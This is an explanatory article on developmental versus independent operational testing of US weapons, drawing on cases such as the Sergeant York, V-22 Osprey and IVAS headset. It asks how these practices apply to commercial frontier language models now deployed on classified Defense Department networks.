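# Operational and developmental testing of frontier AI models in classified military and intelligence work

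## Two kinds of test, and language models on classified networks

A US weapon or military computer system normally goes through developmental testing and then operational testing before the armed forces adopt it widely. The company that builds the system and the government office that buys it run or commission developmental tests to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. An independent organisation runs operational tests to find out whether typical users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions.

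The practice developed around tanks, aircraft and missiles. In the past two years the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has brought commercial large language models onto its networks, including secret ones. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and write software. How the two kinds of test apply to them is much less settled than it is for missiles, so missiles are the easier place to start.

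### A missile on the range and in the field

Suppose the Army wants a new shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The missile and its figures are invented, but the procedure is the usual one. The Army writes down what it needs, such as a weapon that one soldier can carry and that destroys a tank two kilometres away by day or night. A company, the developer, wins the contract. A program office, the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost and schedule, manages the work. Early on, this office drafts a test master plan, which fixes in advance what the testers will test, how, and against which thresholds. The plan has to come early because almost everyone involved will later have a reason to change the thresholds.

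The company's engineers then bolt the launcher to a stand and fire. They freeze some missiles and bake others, and they record every flight. When a fin sticks, they redesign it and fire again. Government testers repeat the most important measurements. Specialists who know the weapon's quirks do the firing, and a failure at this stage is useful because it is still cheap to repair. The results go to the program manager, who decides what to fix and when the missile is ready for harsher testing.

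The Army Test and Evaluation Command takes over for the operational test. It is the Army's operational test agency, the organisation that plans and runs the service's operational tests. The Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps each have their own. The command borrows an ordinary infantry company, gives the soldiers the same training course that later units will get, and sends them into a mock battle against an opponent who hides, moves and lays smoke. The soldiers carry the missile as the factory will make it. That exact version and configuration is the test article, and the results apply only to it unless someone can show that a later version behaves the same way.

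Suppose the missile hit nine targets in ten from the stand, but soldiers in the field hit only four in ten because the seeker needs twelve seconds to lock on and they don't want to kneel in the open that long. The missile meets its specification but is not effective, because testers define effectiveness as whether users can accomplish the mission with the system. They judge separately whether the system is suitable, meaning reliable, usable and supportable enough for service. A launcher may be effective but unsuitable if its batteries die on the second night or only the company's technician can repair it.

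The Army's testers report to the Army's leaders. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), which Congress created in 1983, reports separately. For major programs, this office approves the operational test plan, then gives the Secretary of Defense and Congress its own opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the results show the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat when used by what federal law calls "typical military users". It must report before the department moves to full-rate production. The Secretary and Congress receive this report because they can decline to buy a weapon that soldiers cannot use, whereas a fault such as a sticking fin is reported to the person who can redesign the fin.

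### The same questions for a language model

Missile testers rely on the physics changing smoothly between test conditions, an assumption they seldom have to think about. If a missile flies properly at minus twenty degrees and at plus forty, it will very probably fly properly at ten, so a few dozen well-chosen shots can take the place of thousands.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, drops that assumption for many AI components. It says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for them, for reasons that include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, and a complicated relationship between behaviour and training data. An analyst who rewords a question may get a different answer, and testers have no physical law to predict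 which rewordings are harmless. Older AI, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, does not have this problem, and the manual leaves it to ordinary software testing. A model that has learned its own procedure from examples may have billions of internal numbers, few of which a person can interpret.

The Department of Defense responds mainly by starting earlier. Test teams join while developers are still training the model, and testing becomes a "continuum" instead of separate events. Developmental testers also assess questions that look somewhat operational, such as whether users trust the system to the right degree. This blurs the boundary between the two kinds of test but does not change who runs each one or who reads the result. The manual's first release, in February 2025, left problems specific to generative AI, which includes language models, to later editions. Ten months later, the department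 opened a generative AI service to its whole workforce.

The test article is also less obvious. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time. The familiar families are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. On its own, such a model takes in text or images and produces a reply. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. It might search a database, read the results, choose the next search and then draft a report. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, interface and human users. An integrator is the company or government team that builds a vendor's model into a military or intelligence system. It decides which documents the model can reach and how its answers appear on screen.

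The model's developer supplies one component of the system under test, whereas one company was responsible for nearly all of the missile. Two systems that use the same model can fail for entirely different reasons.

### Secret networks

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do to national security. Access to a special access program requires admission to that particular program as well as a clearance. SIPR is the network for secret material, and JWICS is the network for top secret material. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that the department will put frontier models on both networks and into special access programs, as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

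Cloud computing has its own scale, the Impact Levels, which set what kind of data a hosting environment may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data and covers sensitive, non-public information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is the customary label for top secret.

These levels describe the security of the place where the data are stored. A model at Level 5 has passed an examination of its hosting, but the level doesn't measure the quality of its answers. An authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system on a department network, also depends on whether an official accepts the security risk. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, called this permission a bottleneck and said that the whole path to it, from the first public solicitation, "could be 18 months", according to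 Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. But the department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Much of the public talk of "testing" military AI concerns security approval, which a system can get without anyone observing an analyst try to use it.

Neither SIPR nor JWICS has an open connection to the internet, which limits what a vendor can learn about its own product. When an ordinary customer uses ChatGPT, the request travels to computers that OpenAI controls or rents, so the company can notice problems and correct them. On a classified network, a copy of the model runs on machines inside the boundary. Users' prompts and the model's replies may be secret, so the records stay inside with people who hold the right clearances. Data can enter the network more easily than it can leave. A new version of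 a model can be brought in after inspection, but a description of the failure that made it necessary may be too sensitive to send back to the vendor.

Computing power is also scarce on classified networks. Mazol said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund secure ones under the name "AI Arsenal" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A test team putting ten thousand trial questions to a model on a secret network presumably has to compete with analysts for computing time.

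### What is in use, and for what

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is behind the main deployments, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the new term marks no technical advance and changes no existing regulation. The office's job is to get AI tools to users quickly, which puts it on the building and buying side of the division between the two kinds of test, although it has also written frameworks for testing AI. Its redesigned website names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell Vincent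 who directs its largest program. Testers have a practical reason to know, because a program's director would normally receive its developmental test reports.

The most widely used service is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, all at Impact Level 5. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's version came after "months of security testing". It is mainly for paperwork, such as planning, policy, logistics, administration and travel forms. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people have used the portal, and according to Mazol, half a million use it more or less daily.

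Officials disagree about what GenAI.mil can do. One said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on it, while another complained in September of being unable to build agents there or connect the portal to an inbox, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Perhaps the first was counting saved chatbot instructions as agents, while the second meant programs that act on their own. The second official also said work that takes four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. That is one person's estimate, and the models differed too, but the official blamed the missing connections. Testing a model on its own would not reveal this problem, because the connections are part of the deployed system.

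Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, sensor data and other streams for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. All US combatant commands use it. Stanley said that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. The number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the war against Iran, and the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The system is also expanding beyond targeting to logistics, supply and budget data. In March the deputy secretary of defense directed that Maven become a program of record, a lasting program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal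 year. Such programs are more likely to have test master plans and operational test reports than software that an office has licensed for a trial.

Stanley credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure is weak evidence of effectiveness because it measures only the pace of the work. An operational tester would also want to know how many of the targets were the right ones, how often an officer caught an error before the strike, and how the same staff would have done without the software.

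Agent Network, which the January strategy set up, is at an earlier stage. It is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. If it succeeds, the test article will be an agent that takes many steps between human checks.

### The change of vendor

Until this year, Claude did much of the classified work, analysing intelligence for the department inside Maven. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, saying it must be free to put the software it buys to any lawful use.

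The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). "Testing" here could mean anything from engineers comparing answers to a trial with working analysts. Anthropic sued, and a federal district judge found the designation illegal in August. An appeals court sided with the Pentagon a month later, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

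On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published in Prensa Libre. Any evidence from testing Maven with Claude now applies to an earlier version of the system.

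Michael, whose office publishes the department's manual on developmental testing of AI, told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either of the others. This may well be true, but both kinds of test exist to provide better evidence than a second-hand account of users' preferences from the official in charge of the switch, with no threshold set beforehand.

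Michael thinks relying on a single model is a mistake whoever the vendor is, because a different company takes the lead every month or so, and wants several models available at once. An analyst at a secret terminal may therefore use one company's model inside another company's software, on a network the model's developer cannot see into, and the model may have been replaced since the spring. Who should test such a system, on what, and with what power to stop it?

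## What independent operational tests caught and missed

The argument for independent operational tests rests mostly on a handful of past weapons that looked acceptable, or at least repairable, until ordinary troops used them. Somebody in the program had often noticed the faults earlier, but the operational test measured how they affected the mission, and the results went to someone who could stop the purchase.

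### Before 1983

In the trials that first won the M16 rifle support, troops fired cartridges loaded with one kind of gunpowder. For mass production, the Army then chose a different powder, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue inside it. The Army knew about the faster firing and let the manufacturer, Colt, keep using the old powder in acceptance tests. Soldiers in Vietnam received the new cartridges, often without cleaning kits, and their rifles jammed in combat. A House subcommittee investigated in 1967 and put much of the blame on the powder.

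The Army issued a different article from the one it had tested. A trial with the issued ammunition and cleaning gear would very likely have produced the same jams on a range. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on them, since the Army had already received a warning and worked around it. During the 1970s the services built up test agencies separate from their program offices, and the operational test office (DOT&E) followed in 1983.

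### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted 614 of them, for $4.04 billion, to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. It planned to go from start to first service in six and a half years, when comparable weapons averaged about twelve, according to *Sergeant York* (1986), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates spending for Congress.

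To save time, the Army let two companies compete for 29 months with very little supervision, told them to use proven components, and planned to start production before most of the testing was done. Ford Aerospace won in May 1981. Its contract gave the Army options to buy guns at fixed prices on set dates, whatever the tests had shown by then, so waiting for more results looked expensive.

A check test that winter did not show that Ford had fixed all the prototype's faults, but Army and Pentagon officials still supported the first purchase. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in the durability test. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the Army fired about 3,600 rounds and that the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army said only that it had completed fewer test events than planned.

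By 1984 the Pentagon's leaders were uneasy enough to order a five-day trial with three production guns. Ford's staff did the repairs and helped process the data, and the trial settled little. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger then held back further production until the Army had run a full developmental test and a full operational test on production guns.

In the developmental test, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 contract specifications, or about 87%. Some of the shortfalls were serious. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures, but the contract required 260.

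The operational test, from April to June, consisted of simulated 30-minute battles. Testers compared how many friendly forces survived air attack when defended by the Sergeant York and when defended by the Vulcan, the older gun it was meant to replace. To pass, the Sergeant York had to cut losses by 27 to 36% compared with the Vulcan. Helicopters hovered out of its reach and fired on the troops it was guarding. The gun was ready for use at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, and the Army's test agency estimated that counting waits for supplies and paperwork would have lowered the figure to 33%.

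A gun can meet its range specification and still lose to a helicopter that stays outside that range. Ford's warranty required the company to correct, at no extra charge, any failure to meet the specifications, but it did not cover performance in battle.

Several groups then read the same data and disagreed, which bears more directly on independence. The Army centre that ran the experiment thought 51 valid trials were too few and too varied to support firm conclusions, so it gave more weight to the 1,200 or so occasions on which the gun could have engaged an aircraft. It concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency reduced the sample further by dropping some trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun met the criteria, although it acknowledged their limits. The Army Secretary's office then declared the gun significantly better than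 the Vulcan and left out the caveat. The Defense Department disputed this account of a verdict that became more favourable at each higher level, and said that the later evaluators had more and better data.

DOT&E, then about two years old, found that the gun was a small improvement on the Vulcan but had not adequately protected friendly forces, and was unsuitable because it was so often out of service. Weinberger accepted those findings and cancelled the program on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. Congress, however, had agreed to release the money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met "the performance specifications of its contract", Time reported. Developmental tests check whether a system meets such specifications, and a slightly better gun might have passed one and still failed to protect friendly forces.

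The dispute over the Bradley fighting vehicle, which accounts of test reform often discuss alongside the Sergeant York, was about live-fire testing rather than operational testing. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working in the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire realistic anti-tank weapons at Bradleys carrying fuel and ammunition, as they would in war. The Army resisted at first, then ran the tests and changed the vehicle's armour and ammunition storage. In 1986 Congress made live-fire tests a legal requirement. These tests show what a hit does to a vehicle and its crew, not whether the crew can do its job.

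### The Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two large rotors forward and flies like a propeller aircraft. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace helicopters that dated from the 1960s.

Developmental flight testing began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. The program made up some of the time by cutting tests. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) describes one set of tests, which covered how the aircraft handled at various speeds, weights and rates of descent. The program cut the planned 103 test conditions to 49 and flew 33 of them. The 16 it skipped involved heavy aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots.

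Slow flight matters because it can expose a helicopter to a hazard called vortex ring state. A helicopter that descends quickly with little forward speed can sink into the air its own rotor is pushing down and lose lift. In an Osprey, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, which rolls the aircraft over. In 1995, safety engineers had recorded loss of lift as a remote but potentially catastrophic hazard, but they did not foresee the roll. Pilots later flew ten test points below 40 knots. The Navy's aviation command ended the testing there after the operational test team said it could work within a limit of 800 feet per minute at low speed, according to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four outside experts whom the Secretary of Defense appointed after the crashes.

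During the Osprey's operational evaluation in April 2000, two of the aircraft approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, at night. The second was descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute, at about 40 knots, when it rolled and crashed, killing nineteen Marines. The flight manual contained the descent limit, but a wording error had put it in a paragraph about a different problem.

The operational test revealed the hazard only through a crash, which is hard to count as a success for operational testing. Finding the limits of safe flight is a job for specialist pilots at a safe height, but the program had cut that work short. An operational crew then reached those limits 300 feet above the ground with passengers on board. After the crash, test pilots resumed the work and learned what they could have learned earlier. They entered vortex ring state seven times in 57 test events, always below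 40 knots and at sink rates of 2,600 feet per minute or more.

The evaluation resumed and ended with mixed results. Over 804 flight hours, the Osprey met all 13 of its key requirements, including range, speed and payload. But it averaged only 0.6 flight hours between failures, short of the required 1.4, and needed 18.6 hours of mechanics' work per flight hour, above the limit of 11. The ageing CH-46 helicopter did better on both measures.

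The program manager objected that the requirement for time between failures had risen by 30% in 1999, after engineers had settled the design. But the Osprey would also have missed the earlier threshold of about 1.1 hours. A fairer defence is that many of the failures were minor. After some early production defects were dealt with, the aircraft flew 18 hours between aborted missions, slightly better than the 17 required.

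Again, two sets of evaluators disagreed, this time about the Osprey. *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*, an October 2000 Navy announcement by Dady, reports that the Navy's operational test command found the aircraft effective, and suitable for land-based operations. In November the command's head recommended it for the whole fleet, partly because of 118 improvements that the US Marine Corps cited. DOT&E called it effective but not suitable. The disagreement arose partly because DOT&E judged the aircraft as tested, while the Marine Corps pointed to the one it expected to receive. According to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey*, the Navy postponed full production because of DOT&E's findings.

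In December another Osprey crashed, in North Carolina, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had failed, and a fault in the flight-control software turned a manageable failure into a loss of control. Laboratory tests and more than four years of flying, including the operational evaluation, had not exposed the software fault.

A test of this size could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a type of accident happens at a constant average rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So if testers fly 804 hours without such an accident, they can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once in about 268 hours. That rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft that carries troops. Evidence about rare faults has to come from other sources, such as tests that deliberately try to make components fail in combination.

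The Marine Corps grounded the V-22 fleet, and the program redesigned the hydraulic lines, mapped the dangerous descent rates and gave pilots a cockpit warning. In September 2005 DOT&E found the new version effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full production that month, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*. Safety concerns continued, and in February 2026 Moldafsky told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* that better oversight and information sharing would improve safety.

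### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is a headset that Microsoft developed from its HoloLens goggles. It shows soldiers maps, mission information and night-vision images. The Army meant to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it.

Soldiers tried IVAS prototypes from 2019 onwards, so users were involved much earlier than in the Sergeant York program. A squad using an early version was more aware of its surroundings and navigated better, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. Testing also revealed faults, and the Army replied in Janes' *US Army IVAS problems fixed since DOT&E findings* that it had dealt with most of them or would do so before fielding. Janes noted that DOT&E's report for 2021 had already described headaches, nausea and neck strain.

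The program also treated user acceptance as a core measure and surveyed soldiers on whether they liked the headset, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). But it had not set a minimum level of acceptance, so any disappointing survey could still count as progress. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste nearly $22 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use, as Task & Purpose later reported.

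In May and June 2022 the Army ran an operational demonstration in which soldiers used both the headset and their ordinary equipment. With the headset, they hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. According to DOT&E, a majority reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain or nausea, and the soldiers preferred their ordinary equipment. Bloomberg News' *Microsoft's Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) reported that more than 80% of those with discomfort felt it in under three hours. Like the Osprey, the headset could pass on one measure and fail on another that mattered to its users, since a version of it had met its requirement for time between major breakdowns in an earlier soldier event.

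According to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022), Nickolas Guertin, then director of DOT&E, advised the Army to improve the headset before fielding it widely. He did not call it a failure. The Army largely followed his advice. DOT&E reported that the Army used a second version, IVAS 1.1, to correct some faults and commissioned a new design, IVAS 1.2.

The new design never had an operational test. According to DOT&E, program staff ran their own events with soldiers in fiscal 2024, and in April 2025 the Army cancelled the planned operational assessment, stopped production, and let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril. Seck's *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* recounts that the Army had invested nearly $2 billion, and that GAO found three versions of the headset were not ready for soldiers and would stay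 in a warehouse.

The 2022 trial seems to have changed the Army's plans, but it can't be credited with the whole difference between the $22 billion and the $2 billion. Congress had already cut the program's budget, the inspector general had published a warning, and soldiers had been complaining for years. The trial made those complaints much harder to set aside because it included a comparison. Headaches might be acceptable if the headset helped soldiers shoot better, but the comparison showed that they shot worse with it.

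### A commercial program in military clinics

Software can fail in the same way without visibly hurting anyone. MHS Genesis, the US military's electronic health record, was built around a commercial product that civilian hospitals were already using. In late 2017 testers watched staff do their normal work at three military medical sites in Washington State. The staff could satisfactorily complete only 56% of 197 tasks, and they rated the system's usability 37 out of 100. DOT&E concluded in April 2018 that the system was neither effective nor suitable.

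The causes included missing functions, poor training and weak help-desk support, and a test of the software alone would not reveal the last two. The Pentagon paused the rollout to work on the problems and resumed it in 2019. The product had succeeded with civilian customers, but the department had learned less from that than it hoped about how the product would work in its own clinics, with its own procedures and staff.

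### How often systems fail

DOT&E's annual counts give a better sense of how common failure is than famous failures do. They cover the systems it evaluated each fiscal year (October to September). The table gives the number that received a full pass on each question. "Survivable" means able to keep working under attack, including cyberattack.

| | 2016–23 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 82 of 154 (53%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
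| Suitable | 70 of 147 (48%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 37 of 121 (31%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

DOT&E judged roughly half of these systems not fully effective and about half not fully suitable. Almost all of them would have been through some developmental testing by then, so passing those tests was a poor guide to how they would perform with users. The 2025 counts come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the earlier counts come from the previous year's report.

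The figures are easy to read too much into, however, because a system that misses a full pass may still have earned a partial one. Of the 154 systems that DOT&E judged for effectiveness between 2016 and 2023, it called 47 partially effective and only 25, or 16%, not effective. Outright failure was more common on suitability, at 37%. The usual causes in recent years have been unreliable hardware and software, poor training and weak network connections, which are probably easier to find early than a gun's inability to reach a helicopter.

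The 2025 figures cover too few systems, and not a random sample of them, to show that weapons got worse. Even if the sample were random, a result of 4 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 69%, and the 3 in 13 for suitability with a rate from about 5 to 54%. The sample isn't random because DOT&E watches programs that are large, militarily important or of special interest to Congress, and it reports when a decision is due. It also cut its oversight list from 265 systems in September 2024 to 173 a year later.

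The office also judges whether the tests themselves were adequate. In 2025 it rated 16 of 26 tests adequate, 6 partially adequate and 4 inadequate, close to the pattern of earlier years. Its reasons for the lower ratings included test versions that differed from the fielded ones, unvalidated simulations and too little data. In 10 of its 28 system reports that year, it lacked the data to judge at least one of the main questions, so a system may have avoided a bad verdict only because it was not properly tested.

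Three outside studies help explain these rates. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed developmental testing in 2008 because so many systems were failing on suitability in their operational tests. It blamed programs' neglect of reliability engineering earlier in development and the government's loss of many experienced testers. It mainly recommended designing for reliability from the start and continuing to test and repair systems during development. On this view, a high failure rate in operational tests is mainly evidence of weak developmental testing, and harsher operational tests would do little to fix the problem.

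The National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, reached a compatible conclusion in *Reliability Growth* (2015). Developmental tests tend to be gentler on equipment than field use is, so they overestimate its reliability and programs enter operational testing before they are ready, a pattern the Osprey fits closely.

The Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found that many operational tests were too small to support a simple pass or fail. A tester who wants 90% confidence that a system works at least 95% of the time needs 45 successes in a row, since 45 is the smallest power at which 0.95 falls below 0.1. Few programs can stage 45 full test battles. The Council recommended better experimental design and, where the evidence justified it, combining data from developmental and operational tests. This would make better use of scarce trials,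 but testers who use the developer's data also have to check how it was collected.

### Whether testing makes programs late

In 2011, DOT&E and the Pentagon's developmental test office reviewed 67 delayed programs to check a common complaint from program managers, that operational tests delay weapons. In most of the programs, testing had exposed poor performance that needed fixing. Problems conducting the tests, such as an unavailable range, contributed to the delay in far fewer.

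These offices had an obvious interest in the answer, and the dispute is partly about what "cause" means. If a test reveals a fault that takes engineers a year to repair, both the fault and the test can be said to have caused the delay, because without the test the weapon would have reached the troops a year sooner with the fault still in it. It is more useful to compare the delay with the consequences of finding the fault later, but data from the 67 programs can't show what those would have been.

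The Sergeant York was running about three and a half years late when Weinberger cancelled it. GAO attributed the delay mainly to a funding cut, production problems and a pause for more operational testing, so testing accounted for some of it. But the funding was cut partly because the Army had so little test information to show the people who controlled the budget. The Osprey program dropped developmental tests to recover its schedule, and full production came almost five years after DOT&E's first report. Some of that delay would have happened whatever the tests showed, because the hydraulic system needed redesign.

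### Which findings were new

An operational test is most clearly worth its cost when it reveals something nobody knew. In the weapon cases above, that happened less often than the usual accounts suggest.

The Army's developmental testers saw by 1982 that the Sergeant York was unreliable. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examined the Osprey before its operational evaluation and named low reliability as the most significant risk to that evaluation. The board still approved the aircraft for the evaluation because there were plans to fix the faults. The Osprey program asked for 21 waivers, including for flight in icing conditions and air combat manoeuvres. When the inspector general questioned the waived requirements in August 2000, the Navy answered that none of the deficiencies was major, according to the Department of Defense. IVAS wearers had reported headaches at least a year before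 the 2022 trial.

The newer findings were mostly about the consequences of using a system, such as how many friendly forces were lost while the Sergeant York was defending them, or how well soldiers shot with the headset compared with their old equipment. Such results require a realistic mission and a basis for comparison, which developmental tests usually lack. They also change the argument inside the department, because a manager can much more easily promise to raise the hours between failures than promise that soldiers will stop preferring their old goggles.

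The V-22 panel examined whether the Osprey's operational evaluation had uncovered new dangers, and concluded that DOT&E's analysis had added no new safety issues apart from vortex ring state. This is a reasonable limit to expect of an operational test, because a few hundred hours of typical missions will reveal common problems but can easily miss one as rare as the problem that caused the North Carolina crash.

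Some faults appear only in war. One was the M16's jamming, although the Army had some of the evidence beforehand. Another was the timing error that left a Patriot battery unable to stop the missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in 1991. An operational test can include only the conditions its planners think of and can afford, and an enemy can create others.

Officials have also gone ahead despite bad test results. The Army bought 146 Sergeant Yorks in two batches while GAO urged caution, because the fixed prices were attractive and managers believed that proven components would work in the end. Going ahead turned out reasonably well for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army developed under a similar accelerated plan and put into full production with known reliability and accuracy problems. Its reliability was only 1% below the minimum, it had been through a second operational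 test, and it reached the troops in about six years. An official who overrules a tester may be making a sensible bet about what engineers can fix, and the tester helps by showing beforehand how large that bet is.

### Why there is no clean comparison

A researcher measuring what independence adds would want to compare two similar groups of weapons, one with independent operational tests and one without, but no such groups exist. Since 1983 the law has covered nearly all major programs, and those that do not get full testing tend to be smaller, more urgent or on a faster buying route, so they differ in other ways too. Comparing weapons from before and after 1983 does not isolate the effect of independence either, because technology, budgets and the services' own test agencies all changed over the same period.

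The rocket system and the Sergeant York both used existing technology and a short competition, but only the rocket plan set aside time for a final operational test before full production. The comparison is imperfect because the rocket launcher was also a much simpler machine, with no radar and no need to hit a moving target. GAO gave this simplicity as one reason for its success.

Better evidence comes from the two cases in which different evaluators judged the same test. For both the Sergeant York and the Osprey, the service's operational test agency reached a more favorable conclusion than DOT&E did. The data were largely the same, so the difference must have come from the evaluators' criteria or from how much credit they gave to promised repairs. Two famous disputes are a small and biased sample, since cases where evaluators agree get less attention. The Army's own experimenters also found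 the Sergeant York ineffective, so people inside a service can evidently reach a harsh conclusion. Their finding did not become the Army's official position, and the Secretary of Defense had a separate report from DOT&E to weigh against the Army's.

Independent testing also changes what people do before the test, and this may matter more than anything the test finds. Some managers presumably fix faults early because they expect soldiers and outside evaluators to find them, though no one can count those repairs. Others put off difficult tests because a bad result makes a program vulnerable to cuts. GAO found this incentive across many weapon programs. The V-22 panel similarly complained that Pentagon testing had become "largely a report card" and had crowded out tests that engineers run to learn how a design behaves. If GAO and the panel are right, the threat of a bad operational test result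 may help explain why descent tests were missing before the crash at Marana.

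## Who counts as an independent tester

The Sergeant York gun's operational testers worked for the Army, which wanted the gun, but not for Ford, which built it, or for the program office that bought it. They interpreted its test results more favorably than DOT&E did. "Independent" has at least four meanings, and whether these testers were independent depends on which one is used.

Testers are independent of the builder if nobody who designed the system runs or grades the test. They are independent of the buyer's schedule and budget if they don't lose money or promotion when a test is slow, expensive or embarrassing. They have independent access to data if they can get the records they need without permission from the people whose work they are judging. They can report independently if their findings reach someone outside the program before anyone inside it can edit them. An organisation can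 have one of these kinds of independence without the others. For example, a university team may have had no part in building the system, but if it works from the manufacturer's summary of the data and needs the manufacturer's permission to publish, its opinion is worth little more than the manufacturer's.

### From the 1970 panel to the 1983 law

In July 1969 President Nixon and his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, appointed a panel of outsiders to study how the Defense Department worked. The panel's staff spoke to more than 60 specialists in operational testing. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970), which the panel printed without necessarily endorsing, describes three arrangements. The Navy had a test force that reported to the head of the Navy. The Army's test command was part of the command that developed the Army's equipment. The Air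 Force left most operational testing to the commands that would fly the aircraft.

The Army apparently held that its testers' integrity kept them objective, regardless of how it was organised. The staff disagreed, and their best evidence came from the Air Force. Until 1957, the Air Force had an independent proving ground command in Florida that reported directly to the service's chief. The command grew large, expensive and slow, and when budgets tightened, the Air Force shrank it and put it under the developer. The staff wrote that it soon lost the ability to run effective operational tests, and they traced some of the Air Force's early problems in Vietnam to tests that nobody ran in those years. But the command lost much of its money and its independence at the same time, so we can't tell from its decline which loss did more harm.

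The staff had little more faith in users as testers, because they thought the Air Force's flying commands lacked the people and facilities for the job and were not particularly interested in it. Independence did not guarantee good tests either. The Navy's force had the most logical organisation of the three, but it produced few hard data because it relied on the judgment of experienced officers.

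The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel wrote in its *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) that funds for operational tests came out of several larger budgets and that officials could easily divert them. It therefore recommended a separate budget category, and it also wanted an assistant secretary for all testing and a new agency to oversee it. Its staff had proposed something smaller, a group of at most about 40 professionals with its own budget, reporting to the deputy secretary of defense.

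Congress took 13 years to act. In July 1983, *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983) traced the campaign for an independent test office back to the panel. The Senate had backed such an office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), and DOT&E's founding law took effect in November 1983.

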